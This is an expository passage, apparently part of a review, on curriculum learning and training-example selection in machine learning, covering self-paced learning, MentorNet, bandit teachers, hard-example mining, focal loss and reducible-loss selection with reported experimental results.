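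There are endless ways to turn a function into a convex one. A companion paper, *On the Link between Gaussian Homotopy Continuation and Convex Envelopes* (Mobahi and Fisher, 2015), gives a reason to choose Gaussian smoothing. The ideal convex starting point is arguably the function's convex envelope, the highest convex function that nowhere rises above it. A known differential equation gradually turns any function into its envelope, but it has no exact solution. Mobahi and Fisher proved that Gaussian smoothing is the best linear approximation to a slightly modified form of this equation, for functions close to zero. Gaussian smoothing is therefore optimal in a narrow sense, and some functions never become convex however much one smooths them.

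Continuation methods have stronger guarantees in special cases. *On Graduated Optimization for Stochastic Non-Convex Problems* (2015) describes a family of functions with several minima on which a continuation algorithm provably reaches the global minimum. Nobody has shown that the loss of a large neural network belongs to such a family.

### Does a curriculum smooth the loss?

Bengio and colleagues compare the early stages of a curriculum to the smoothed function in a continuation method. Easy examples define a training loss that is easier to minimize, and each stage starts from the parameters that the previous stage found. But a curriculum changes the data, whereas Gaussian smoothing keeps all the data and averages the loss over nearby parameter values. *Curriculum Learning: A Survey* (2021) describes continuation as a curriculum applied to the performance measure.

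Dropping examples can even make a loss rougher. Suppose a model has one parameter, x, and two training examples, whose losses are x² − 2 cos 5x and x², apart from constants. Their average is the rippled bowl from before. Dropping the first example leaves a smooth bowl, but dropping the second makes the ripples twice as high. A difficulty score based on sentence length or human ratings is not designed to drop the example that causes the ripples. Even a smooth early loss can lead training to the wrong parameters, as it did when Elman's network learned "or" and then could not learn XOR.

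The 2009 experiments don't fit the continuation analogy especially well either. Continuation is a way to reach a lower training loss, but Bengio and colleagues found that their curricula gave lower test error for the same training error. They compared this effect to regularization (any change to training that reduces overfitting) but did not settle its cause. Both toy classifiers also had convex losses, which have no bad local minima to avoid. As Saglietti and colleagues point out, if training on a convex loss runs until it converges, the result depends only on the data in the final stage, so a curriculum can affect only the speed of training.

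Continuation also depends on small steps, which keep each minimum close to the next, yet the shapes curriculum worked with a single jump. Shin and Alvarez-Melis tested the role of gradual steps more directly by comparing two schedules that began with the same mostly easy distribution and ended with the same mostly hard one. One schedule moved gradually through the intermediate levels of difficulty, while the other blended the two distributions in changing proportions. With the medium training budget, the gradual schedule averaged 72.1 percent on the hardest level and the blend 72.6, compared with 66.1 for random sampling. The two schedules were just as close with the small and large budgets. The gradual schedule got more accuracy from each hard example it used, but it did not produce a better final model on the hardest cases.

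Researchers have since come to doubt that bad local minima are the main obstacle in training large networks. An easier early loss could still help, for example by making gradients less noisy or by removing flat regions where descent is slow. These effects would be more likely to speed up training than to improve the final model.

### Learning to Execute and mixed schedules

Zaremba and Sutskever (2014), in *Learning to Execute*, found that a plain easy-to-hard schedule could be worse than no curriculum. They trained an LSTM, a recurrent network with memory cells that can hold information over long stretches, to read short Python programs one character at a time and produce the number that each would print. A typical program sets a variable to 8584, adds 920 to it eight times, adds two more numbers and prints 25011. Difficulty depended on the number of digits in the program's numbers (its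 length) and on how many operations were combined (its nesting). They compared four schedules:

- Baseline: every program has the target length and nesting.
- Naive: training starts at length 1 and nesting 1. Length goes up by one whenever progress stops. Once it reaches the target, nesting goes up by one and length returns to 1.
- Mixed: each program gets a random length and nesting, up to the target values, throughout training.
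- Combined: each program comes from either the naive or the mixed schedule.

The naive schedule was sometimes less accurate than the baseline, even though the baseline trained only on the hardest programs. The combined schedule was the most accurate in every setting of the program task. It also reached 99 percent accuracy at adding two nine-digit numbers, far above the naive schedule. At repeating back a string of 5 to 65 digits, the mixed and combined schedules always did better than the naive schedule and the baseline, but the combined schedule did not always do better than the mixed one.

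Most later studies would call the mixed schedule random order, because it draws from all difficulties throughout. Comparing it with the combined schedule is therefore the better test of whether a progression helps. The progression helped consistently on programs but not on repeating digits, where variety alone seems to account for much of the gain over the baseline.

Zaremba and Sutskever suggest that a network trained only on five-digit numbers may spread the digits over all its memory cells, because nothing in its training rewards leaving any free. To handle six-digit numbers, it must then compress what it has learned, which may be hard to do by gradient descent. On this account, including a few long numbers from the start prevents the network from using all its memory on short ones. Rohde and Plaut had suggested something similar about networks that begin with simple sentences. In the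 terms of a continuation method, the minimum for five digits may lie far from any good minimum for six. Zaremba and Sutskever call their explanation plausible, but they did not test it by examining the memory cells.

Their accuracy figures are per digit, and the network received the correct earlier digits when predicting each one, even if it had got them wrong. At 99 percent accuracy per digit, it would get only about 90 percent of ten-digit sums completely right if its errors were independent. Training on programs stopped when the learning rate fell to a set level, so the schedules may have used different amounts of compute. The test programs came from the same distribution as the target programs, so the results don't show how well the network would handle longer ones.

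More recent evidence also favours keeping a mixture. Across 20 combinations of task and type of difficulty, Shin and Alvarez-Melis varied how heavily their schedules concentrated on the easiest level at the start and the hardest at the end. Schedules that kept a broader mix at both ends and moved at a moderate pace did best. Those that began almost entirely on the easiest level and ended almost entirely on the hardest did very badly if they moved too fast or too slowly.

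## Letting the learner set the pace: self-paced and competence-based methods, 2010 to 2019

In the decade after Bengio and colleagues' paper, researchers tried to automatically decide which examples count as easy and when to add harder ones. Some used the learner's current loss on each example, and others used how fast it was improving on each task. A popular method for machine translation kept a fixed schedule but described it as the learner's growing competence.

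### The self-paced objective

Kumar, Packer and Koller (2010), in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, worked on models that must fill in missing information as they train. For example, a label may say that a photograph contains an elephant but not where. The algorithm then has to guess the position while learning what elephants look like, and bad early guesses can trap it in a poor local minimum. Kumar and colleagues' solution was to train first on the examples that the model already fits well. They choose the parameters θ and the training set together, by minimizing

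r(θ) + Σ vᵢ · ℓᵢ(θ) − λ · Σ vᵢ.

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, and vᵢ is 1 if the example is in the training set and 0 if not. The term r(θ) penalizes extreme parameter values. The last term gives a credit of λ for each example included, because otherwise the cheapest choice would be to leave them all out. (Kumar and colleagues write 1/K instead of λ.) The algorithm alternates between the two choices:

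1. Train briefly on all the data to get starting parameters.
2. Keep θ fixed and include every example whose loss is below λ.
3. Keep the selection fixed and train on it. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the objective stops falling.
4. Raise λ by 30 percent and go back to step 2. Stop when all the examples are in and the objective no longer improves.

Suppose three examples have losses of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5. Including an example changes the objective by its loss minus λ, so it lowers the objective only if the loss is less than λ.

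| Loss | Change if included, λ = 0.5 | Change if included, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.3 (include) | −0.8 (include) |
| 0.7 | +0.2 (leave out) | −0.3 (include) |
| 1.5 | +1.0 (leave out) | +0.5 (leave out) |

The losses also change as the model trains. If training on the first example lowers the second one's loss from 0.7 to 0.4, the second enters while λ is still 0.5.

Kumar and colleagues compared this method with a standard algorithm that uses all the data throughout. One task was to classify DNA sequences using a short pattern whose position was unknown. The standard algorithm did no better than guessing in 18 of 100 runs, compared with one run for self-paced learning. When they took the best of four random starts, self-paced learning cut the test error for one of five proteins from 35.4 to 30.8 percent, but changed it by at most 0.6 points for the others. On handwritten digits,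 self-paced learning reached a significantly better objective in 15 runs and a worse one in 4, but the best test error improved for only one of four pairs of digits.

These results fit the continuation analogy better than the 2009 experiments do. The last stage minimizes the ordinary objective on all the data, so the earlier stages can affect the result only by leading the search to a different minimum. But self-paced learning took longer on three of the four tasks, averaging 53 minutes on the digits against 18 for the standard algorithm. The extra time could have been spent running the standard algorithm from more random starts.

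### Early mistakes and neglected groups

A learner that chooses examples by its own loss can reinforce its mistakes. Suppose a model starts by associating elephants with grass. Photographs of elephants on grass then have low losses and enter the training set, while those of elephants in rivers stay out. Training on this selection strengthens the association. Similarly, rare classes have little influence on early training, so their losses stay high and a low loss threshold may exclude them altogether.

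Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Paced Learning with Diversity*, describe a detector for videos of rock climbing that first learned from a clip of outdoor bouldering. It went on choosing similar clips and ignored easy ones of indoor walls and snowy mountains. Their remedy sorts the examples into groups, usually by automatic clustering, and adds a bonus of γ√m for each group with m selected examples. The m-th easiest example in a group then enters if its loss is below

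λ + γ(√m − √(m−1)).

With λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.4, the threshold is 0.90 for the easiest example in a group, 0.67 for the next and 0.63 for the third. The example with a loss of 0.7 therefore enters if it is the easiest in its group, but not if its group also contains the example with a loss of 0.2.

On three video datasets, the diversity bonus raised mean average precision, which is high when the correct videos rank near the top. On Hollywood2, a set of film clips, training on everything scored 58.2, plain self-paced learning 63.7 and the version with diversity 66.7. On a set of internet videos with only ten positive examples per event, the scores in the same order were 8.3, 8.6 and 9.8, with the two self-paced scores averaged over ten random starts. Plain self-paced learning varied enough between starts that its lead of 0.3 over training on everything could be chance.

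Another fix, proposed in *Self-Paced Curriculum Learning* (2015) by Jiang, Meng and colleagues, lets a designer restrict the learner's selection weights vᵢ with a rule such as Σ aᵢvᵢ ≤ c. The designer gives a larger coefficient aᵢ to examples that should wait, and the learner can make any selection that keeps the sum within the limit c. On two video-search tests, mean average precision was 10.1 and 7.3 for a fixed curriculum, 10.8 and 8.6 for self-paced learning, and 12.9 and 9.2 for the combination.

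### A hidden loss that ignores outliers

Meng, Zhao and Jiang (2015), in *What Objective Does Self-paced Learning Indeed Optimize?*, proved that self-paced learning minimizes a different loss from the one it appears to use. The proof is short when each example is either in or out. With the best choice of vᵢ, an example contributes ℓᵢ − λ if its loss is below λ, and 0 otherwise. This equals min(ℓᵢ, λ) − λ. Since λ is constant within a stage, the algorithm is minimizing

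Σ min(ℓᵢ, λ),

apart from the penalty r(θ). This is the ordinary loss with a cap on each example. In the worked example with λ = 1, the capped losses add up to 0.2 + 0.7 + 1 = 1.9, and the third example would count as 1 even if its loss were 150.

The result also covers versions with partial weights. If an example with loss s gets weight v(s), the hidden loss for an example with loss ℓ is the area under v from 0 to ℓ. Each round of the algorithm replaces the hidden loss with a simpler function that is never below it and equals it at the current parameters, then minimizes that function. The hidden loss therefore can't rise within a stage. *On Convergence Property of Implicit Self-paced Objective* (2017) later proved that the process converges to critical points of the hidden objective, which need not be its lowest points.

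Statisticians use capped losses to limit the effect of outliers, and wrong labels often act as outliers. If someone has labelled a photograph of a cat "dog", a model that has learned what cats look like will have a high loss on it. Ordinary training then pushes the model towards the wrong answer. With a capped loss, the photograph has no effect once its loss is above the cap, because small changes in the parameters don't change its contribution to the total. Self-paced learning should therefore help with noisy labels, provided that the model learns the general pattern before it memorizes the errors.

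Self-paced learning protects against wrong labels only while its threshold excludes them. Kumar and colleagues' version raises the threshold until every example is included, which removes the protection. The threshold also can't separate mislabeled examples from correctly labeled but difficult ones. A gain on noisy data is weak evidence for easy-to-hard ordering, because permanently leaving out the bad examples could help just as much.

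Tests on noisy data gave mixed results. *Self-Paced Curriculum Learning* reports an experiment in reconstructing 40-by-40 tables of numbers after adding large errors to 40 percent of the entries. With squared error as the loss, the typical reconstruction error was 9.39 for the standard method, 0.26 for self-paced learning, and 0.07 for self-paced learning with outside advice. However, the advice identified the entries with large errors, which a designer would rarely know. Meng and colleagues tested plain self-paced learning on YouTube videos with unreliable labels taken from titles and descriptions. Its mean average precision was 0.414, below the 0.469 from training on everything. It rose to 0.533 when they also ranked groups of videos by how trustworthy their labels were likely to be.

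### MentorNet

*MentorNet* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the threshold with a second neural network that learns how much weight to give each example. Its inputs are the example's loss, how that loss compares with recent losses, the label, and how far training has progressed. Jiang and colleagues trained this network to give correctly labelled examples a high weight, using 5,000 images whose true labels they knew. They updated it twice as the main network changed.

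MentorNet was tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, after some training labels were replaced at random. The table shows a large network's accuracy on correctly labelled images. For CIFAR-100, MentorNet used a weighting learned on CIFAR-10, so it used no verified labels from CIFAR-100.

| Dataset and share of labels replaced | Ordinary training | Self-paced | MentorNet |
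|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 69% | 85% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% | 18% | 28% | 49% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 45% | 55% | 68% |
| CIFAR-100, 80% | 8% | 13% | 35% |

These gains are large, but the ordinary network was at a disadvantage. Jiang and colleagues trained it to the end with settings that worked best on clean data, and they note that stopping earlier might have given a better result. Self-paced learning did worse than ordinary training in some other tests. With a smaller network on CIFAR-10 and 80 percent noise, self-paced learning scored 33 percent and ordinary training 42. On a sample of web images with naturally occurring label errors, ordinary training scored 58.5 percent, self-paced learning 57.6 and MentorNet 63.8.

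MentorNet's learned schedule partly reversed the self-paced one. It gave high-loss examples more weight at epoch 21 than at epoch 76 (an epoch is one pass through the data), whereas a self-paced threshold admits more of them as training goes on. A likely reason is that even correctly labelled examples have high losses early in training, while later a high loss more often indicates a wrong label. Much of MentorNet's benefit therefore probably comes from filtering out mislabelled examples rather than from starting with easy ones.

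### Teachers that follow learning progress

Loss is a poor guide to which task to practise next. A task that the learner has mastered has a low loss, and one that consists of random noise has a high loss forever, but neither has anything left to teach. Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, instead favoured tasks on which the network was improving fastest. They used a bandit algorithm, which learns from experience which of several options pays best, much as a gambler might try different slot machines:

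1. Pick a task at random, using the current probabilities. A small part of the probability is always spread evenly, so that no task disappears.
2. Train the network on a batch from that task.
3. Measure how much the loss on the batch fell, and divide by the time the batch took. This is the reward.
4. Raise the task's probability if the reward was high and lower it if the reward was low.

Prediction gain is the drop in loss on a batch after the network trains on it. It overstates progress on tasks whose examples produce conflicting updates, because an update usually lowers the loss on its own batch even if it doesn't improve performance on the rest of the task. Measuring the drop on a fresh batch from the same task removes this bias but adds noise. Graves and colleagues also tried rewarding increases in the amount of information stored in the network's weights.

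They tested these rewards on "repeat copy", in which a network reads a sequence and writes it out a given number of times. The 169 tasks covered every combination of lengths and repeats from 1 to 13, and the goal was to master the hardest. Training on that task alone failed. With the best information-based reward, the network solved it about twice as fast as with uniform sampling, which picks every task equally often. Prediction gain was somewhat faster than uniform sampling. On a set of 20 question-answering tasks, the network learned faster and completed more tasks with prediction gain, but most of the other rewards were no better than uniform sampling, and some were worse.

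Graves and colleagues called uniform sampling "a surprisingly strong benchmark". They suggested that the tasks a network is learning fastest dominate its updates anyway, so even uniform sampling contains a kind of curriculum.

At about the same time, Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017) developed a similar teacher in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*. It tracks the learner's score on each task and favours tasks where the score is changing fastest in either direction. A falling score suggests that the learner is forgetting the task and needs more practice. On adding nine-digit numbers, the teacher's best versions beat both uniform sampling and Zaremba and Sutskever's combined schedule. When the two numbers could differ in length, uniform sampling was competitive and a hand-made curriculum was hard to beat. Matiisen and colleagues also trained an agent to navigate mazes in Minecraft.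 Training on the final maze alone produced no progress and uniform sampling was slow, while the automatic teacher did about as well as a hand-tuned curriculum. Each of these results comes from only three runs.

An independent test of prediction gain found no dependable advantage. *An Empirical Comparison of Syllabuses for Curriculum Learning* compared it with uniform sampling, training on the hardest task alone and three hand-made schedules, using ten runs of each. For performance on the hardest task, the fastest method depended on the problem:

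- Copying a sequence once: training on the hardest task alone was 2.2 times as fast as prediction gain, which came next.
- Repeat copy: the hand-made schedules were 3.5 times as fast as uniform sampling, which was in turn twice as fast as prediction gain. Four of the ten prediction-gain runs failed to reach a low error.
- Recalling which item followed another in a list: only prediction gain solved the problem in the time allowed.

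The study also tested the networks on cases harder than any in training, and no schedule consistently did better than the others. Networks that had learned to copy sequences of up to 32 items all failed at 40. On repeat copy, networks trained with most schedules could handle longer sequences but not more repeats. Networks trained with prediction gain solved the recall problem for lists of 12 items but did badly on lists of 16. Learning-progress teachers can speed up training on some problems, but in these tests they did not make the learned skill generalize further.

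### Competence-based pacing in translation

Platanios, Stretcu and colleagues (2019), in *Competence-based Curriculum Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, returned to a fixed ranking of examples. They measured a sentence's difficulty by its length or by its rarity, which is the sum of −log p over its words, where p is a word's frequency in the training data. They call the share of the data available at step t the model's competence, c(t).

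Their main schedule adds new sentences more slowly as the pool grows, because each sentence in a large pool comes up less often and the model needs time to learn from it. They set the rate of growth to dc/dt = P/c for some constant P. This means that c² rises at a constant rate. If c starts at c₀ and reaches 1 at step T, then

c(t) = min(1, √(t(1 − c₀²)/T + c₀²)).

With c₀ = 0.01, training began with the easiest 1 percent of the data. A quarter of the way through the curriculum (t/T = 0.25), c = √(0.25 × 0.9999 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.50, so half the data was available. Halfway through, the share was 71 percent. Adding data at a constant rate would have made only 26 and 50 percent available at those points.

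Although c(t) is called competence, it depends only on the step number, not on how well the model translates. The learner affects the pace only indirectly, through the choice of T. Platanios and colleagues first trained a model without a curriculum and set T to the number of steps it took to reach about 90 percent of its final score. This method requires a full training run without the curriculum before the curriculum can save any time.

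On three translation datasets, models trained with the curricula matched the ordinary model's final quality in up to 70 percent less time. The curricula also raised quality by up to 2.2 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with human translations. According to Platanios and colleagues, earlier translation curricula had mostly sped up training without improving the final model, and one may have made it worse.

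Part of the gain may come from the baseline's settings. On the two smaller datasets, Platanios and colleagues trained Transformers without a learning-rate schedule, although they say Transformers usually rely on one. They also used a close relative of Adam at its default settings, so the curriculum may have acted partly as a higher learning rate, an effect Weber and colleagues later found with Adam.

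Later work on translation kept the general approach but replaced the fixed schedule. *Norm-Based Curriculum Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) tested the square-root method on a large Chinese–English dataset and reported a 2.5-fold speed-up and a BLEU score of 24.30. Its own method, which estimates difficulty and competence from the size of the model's word vectors (the lists of numbers that represent words), gave a 3.3-fold speed-up and a score of 25.25. *Dynamic Curriculum Learning for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2020) points out that models with little training data improve slowly at first, so a schedule based on time may add hard sentences too soon. It sets competence from the model's measured performance on held-out sentences, so a model that improves slowly gets harder sentences more slowly.

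## Training on hard examples first or more often, 2015 to 2026

Self-paced learning begins with examples that the model already fits well, but other researchers argued for the opposite. A well-fitted example usually has a small gradient, so it barely changes the parameters, yet its gradient takes as long to compute as any other. That time might be better spent on examples that the model gets wrong.

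Showing a model hard examples first changes the order of training. Most of the methods in this section instead select hard examples more often, or give their losses more weight, by a rule that stays the same throughout training, so their successes are weak evidence about the effect of order.

### Importance sampling

Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a probability of p. The usual loss is −log p, and its gradient with respect to the classifier's score for that label has size 1 − p. An example predicted at 0.99 therefore produces a gradient of size 0.01, and one predicted at 0.5 produces a gradient 50 times as large.

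Drawing hard examples more often changes the loss that training minimizes. Suppose a model has one parameter and four training examples, whose gradients are 1, 1, 1 and 5. The gradient of the ordinary training loss is their average, 2. If we draw each example with probability proportional to its gradient, we draw the fourth five-eighths of the time, and the average gradient drawn is 3.5. The model is now training on a loss in which the fourth example counts five times as much as each of the others.

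Importance sampling removes this bias by multiplying each gradient by 1/(N·pᵢ), where N is the number of examples and pᵢ is the chance of drawing example i. Here the weights are 2 for the first three examples and 0.4 for the fourth, so every draw contributes exactly 2. The estimate is right on average, and in this case it has no noise. Gradients in a real network point in many directions, so some noise always remains, but sampling in proportion to gradient length minimizes it.

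Measuring the length of every example's gradient would take more computation than it saves. In *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*, Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018) instead calculated an upper limit on it from the network's last layer, which takes only a forward pass (running the network without computing gradients). Their algorithm scores a large random batch and draws a smaller one from it, but only when the expected reduction in noise justifies the extra computation. Early in training it usually doesn't, because all the gradients are about equally long. For the same training time, the method cut training loss by up to a factor of ten and test error by a relative 5 to 17 percent. Since the examples are weighted to keep the objective unchanged, these gains probably come from faster training and might shrink in longer runs.

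### Drawing high-loss examples more often

Loshchilov and Hutter (2015), in *Online Batch Selection for Faster Training of Neural Networks*, left out the correcting weights. They ranked training examples from highest to lowest most recent loss and made the chance of selection fall exponentially with rank. The setting s is the hardest example's chance of selection divided by the easiest example's. With s = 100, 91 percent of draws come from the hardest half of the data.

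On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this made training about five times as fast, or three times as fast with both methods' settings tuned. In preliminary tests on CIFAR-10, however, it did no better than ordinary shuffling. This may be because a network soon classifies nearly all the MNIST digits correctly, so random draws waste more time on examples it already gets right.

Strong selection also made outdated losses a problem. An example's recorded loss changes only when the network sees it again, and its actual loss may have risen in the meantime. With s = 100 million, training was very fast for ten epochs, then stopped improving and sometimes diverged. Recomputing all the losses every second epoch largely fixed this but added about 20 percent more computation.

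Adding importance weights lowered validation accuracy in every case. The weights cancel the extra emphasis on hard examples, so part of the benefit may have come from that emphasis. But rarely drawn examples also get very large weights, which can destabilize training when one is drawn.

Loshchilov and Hutter came closest to testing order when they lowered s from 100 to 1 over 50 epochs, so that training began with mostly hard examples and ended with uniform sampling. This sped up training less than keeping s at 100. The result does not support training on hard examples first, although lowering s also meant that hard examples were used less often overall.

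### Hard-example mining in object detection

Object detectors have an unusually large supply of easy training examples. A detector decides whether each of many regions in an image contains an object, and nearly all the regions are background. In the mid-1990s, researchers training face detectors began to run the detector on new images, add its false alarms to the training set and train again. This method became known as hard negative mining.

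The procedure suits neural networks badly, because training has to stop during each search. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, moved the search inside each training step:

1. Take two images, which together have about 4,000 candidate regions, and compute the loss on every region.
2. Sort the regions by loss, and remove any that overlap heavily with a region of higher loss.
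3. Update the network on the 128 hardest regions that remain.

The standard method chose 128 regions mostly at random, a quarter of them containing objects. Mining hard examples instead raised mean average precision from 67.2 to 69.9 on the PASCAL VOC 2007 set of photographs, and from 19.7 to 22.6 on COCO, a larger and harder set.

Some of the gain came from using more regions rather than harder ones. When Shrivastava and colleagues trained on 2,048 regions per step without mining, the VOC score rose to 68.7, over half of the way from the baseline to the score with mining. They also compared the methods after equal numbers of steps, but a step took 1.00 seconds with mining and 0.57 without, so the baseline could have run for 75 percent more steps in the same time.

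Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, kept all the examples and changed their weights. Their detector examined about 100,000 regions per image, with perhaps a thousand background regions for every object. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, the focal loss is

FL = −(1 − p)^γ · log p.

With γ = 0 this is the ordinary loss. Raising γ shrinks the loss on examples that the model already classifies well. The table shows the effect of γ = 2, which worked best.

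| Probability of correct label | Ordinary loss | Share kept, (1 − p)² | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 81% | 1.865 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 25% | 0.173 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 1% | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.01% | 0.000001 |

Suppose a model assigns the correct class a probability of 0.99 in each of an image's 100,000 background regions and 0.1 in each of its 100 object regions. Under the ordinary loss, the background regions add up to about 1,005 and the object regions to 230, so regions the model already classifies well make up 81 percent of the total. Under the focal loss, the background regions add up to 0.1 and the object regions to 187.

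On COCO, a network trained with the focal loss reached an average precision of 34.0, compared with 31.1 for the ordinary loss with the best weighting of objects against background. A larger network scored 36.0 with the focal loss and 32.8 with the best version of online hard-example mining. Putting still more emphasis on hard examples by raising γ to 5 lowered the smaller network's score to 32.2.

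Lin and colleagues describe the focal loss as the opposite of a robust loss, which limits the influence of outliers. The focal loss is also nearly the opposite of the capped loss that self-paced learning minimizes, because it nearly ignores examples with a low loss, while self-paced learning ignores those with a high loss. Which method is better depends on why some examples have a high loss.

### When a high loss means a bad example

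A mislabelled example, such as a cat labelled "dog", keeps a high loss however well the model has learned. Other examples can't be learned because they are ambiguous, such as a smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7. A method that selects examples with high loss will keep selecting both kinds.

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, showed that choosing high-loss examples can sharply lower accuracy when some labels are wrong. They trained networks on half of CIFAR-10, at each step drawing a large random batch and training on the tenth of it with the highest loss. With clean labels, this method reached 90 percent accuracy, compared with 87 percent for random selection. When they changed 10 percent of the labels at random, it reached only 28 percent, while random selection still reached 85 percent.

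Selecting examples by gradient length failed in the same way and reached 23 percent, but sampling by gradient length with importance weights reached 84 percent. So the harm came from the extra weight on bad examples, which importance sampling cancels. However, the importance-sampled network did only about as well as one trained with random selection.

*Active Bias* (Chang, Learned-Miller and McCallum, 2017) proposed giving more weight to uncertain examples, meaning those that the network sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong during training. The network has little more to learn from examples it always gets right, and those it always gets wrong may be mislabelled or too difficult. One uncertainty score measures how much the predicted probability of the correct label has varied during training. The other is p(1 − p), where p is the average of those probabilities. This score is 0.25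 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9.

Training starts with ordinary sampling because the scores are calculated from results earlier in training. The table shows the test error in percent for four ways of weighting the examples after this initial period, with the first score as the measure of uncertainty.

| Task | Equal weights | Favour hard | Favour easy | Favour uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
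| MNIST digits | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| MNIST, 10% of labels reassigned | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 34.04 | 34.55 | 33.65 | 33.69 |
| Types of question | 17.79 | 17.70 | 17.87 | 17.57 |

Favouring hard examples helped on clean digits but hurt when some labels were wrong, while favouring easy ones had the opposite effect. Favouring uncertain examples did better than weighting all examples equally in all four rows, which is useful because engineers often don't know how noisy their data are. Most of the differences are small, though. Favouring uncertain examples also fails when a network memorizes its training set within a few epochs, because the examples that remain uncertain are then often outliers. Chang and colleagues had to shrink their text models to avoid this.

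They deliberately kept each preference fixed after the initial period, so the table compares kinds of emphasis rather than training orders. They also tried self-paced learning on CIFAR-10, but it usually made no difference.

### Reducible loss

Mindermann and colleagues wanted to find the examples that would most improve predictions on new data. Training on each candidate separately and measuring how far the loss falls on a held-out set would be far too slow, so they used a shortcut based on Bayes' rule. If an example would help the model predict the held-out data, the held-out data must also help the model predict that example. They therefore scored each example by how much its loss would drop if the model also trained on the held-out data.

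In practice, they train a second, usually smaller model on the held-out data alone and use

reducible loss = L(y | x; D_t) − L(y | x; D_ho).

x is the input and y is its label. The first term is the current model's loss on the example, after training on the data D_t. The second is the loss on the same example of the model trained on the held-out data D_ho, and it estimates how much loss would remain even after good training. The invented numbers below show how the score separates four kinds of example.

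| Example | Current loss | Held-out model's loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wrong label | 4.0 | 4.1 | −0.1 |
| Unusual outlier | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| Learnable but not yet learned | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Selecting by loss would take the mislabeled example first and the learnable example third, while selecting by reducible loss takes the learnable example first. On CIFAR-10, selecting by reducible loss reached 91 percent accuracy both with clean labels and with 10 percent of the labels changed.

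The main test used Clothing-1M, a set of over a million clothing photographs from the web, many with wrong labels. Training reached 69 percent accuracy in 30 epochs with random selection and in two with selection by reducible loss. Final accuracy was 72 percent with reducible loss, 70 percent with random selection, and 65 percent with ordinary loss. Across several network designs, selection by reducible loss needed 18 times fewer training steps on average than random selection. The model used to compute the second term of the reducible loss was only 62 percent accurate.

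The saving in computation was much smaller than the saving in training steps. A forward pass takes about a third as much computation as training on an example, so scoring ten candidates to use one takes over three times as much as the training itself. With scoring and the second model included, the method matched the best accuracy of random selection using 2.7 times less computation. Studies differ on which of these to include. *No Train No Gain* (2023), which tested reducible loss on language models, counted scoring as part of the training budget in its main comparison but never counted the second model, because many training runs can share one.

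On the smaller datasets, the second model was trained on data that was not used for the random baseline, which could have given the method an unfair advantage. Mindermann and colleagues checked this by splitting the training set in two and scoring each half with a model trained on the other, and the speed-ups were similar.

Selecting examples by reducible loss may neglect rare cases. An outlier gets a low score because few held-out examples resemble it, so learning it would do little for average accuracy. In a version of CIFAR-100 where 20 classes supplied most of the data, selection by reducible loss picked slightly fewer examples from the rare classes than random selection did, while selection by ordinary loss picked more. This could be a serious fault in a model that must handle unusual cases, and average accuracy would not reveal it.

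### Keeping hard examples when data are plentiful

Researchers can also use difficulty scores to choose which examples to discard before training. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, found that the best choice depends on the size of the initial dataset. They analysed a perceptron trained on labels from another perceptron, the teacher. In this setup, an example is hard if it lies close to the teacher's boundary between the two classes.

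When the training set was large relative to the number of parameters, keeping the hardest examples gave lower test error than keeping a random set of the same size. When the training set was small, keeping the hardest examples was worse than random, and keeping the easiest was better. Easy examples show roughly where the boundary between classes is, which is what matters when data is scarce. With plenty of data, the rough position is soon clear, and only examples near the boundary can refine it. A deep network trained on parts of CIFAR-10 showed the same switch from easy to hard examples as the amount of data grew.

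Sorscher and colleagues varied the size of the dataset and trained each network on one fixed selection, so this result does not necessarily support an easy-to-hard curriculum. A model early in training on a large dataset has also seen little data, but it may not behave like one that has finished training on a small dataset.

In theory, the savings can be large. With random data, the perceptron's error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples, so halving the error takes twice the data. With perfect difficulty scores, the error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept, as long as the share kept shrinks as the original dataset grows. Imperfect scores limit the savings. If the boundary used for scoring is 10 degrees off the true one, keeping less than 24 percent of a very large dataset brings no further gain. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46 percent.

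The difficulty scores used in practice are far from perfect. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, only a few of the measures could select about 80 percent of the data and match the accuracy of training on all of it. All the measures made the classes less balanced, which lowered accuracy until Sorscher and colleagues corrected for it. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that score-based methods are generally unsuitable for keeping 30 percent of the data or less, where the theory predicts the largest savings.

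### Hard examples in language models

Developers of language models use similar scores to choose training text. According to a survey in *Loss-Guided Pretraining Data Selection for Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026), some methods rank documents by a reference model's loss, while DoReMi uses a small model's excess loss to decide how much text to take from each type of source. Excess loss is the small model's loss minus a reference model's loss, so it works much like reducible loss.

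Choosing text by the model's own loss is harder at this scale. *Predictive Batch Scheduling* (2026) notes that keeping an up-to-date loss for each of several billion examples takes too much computation. The losses also carry little information early in training, when the model's predictions are close to random.

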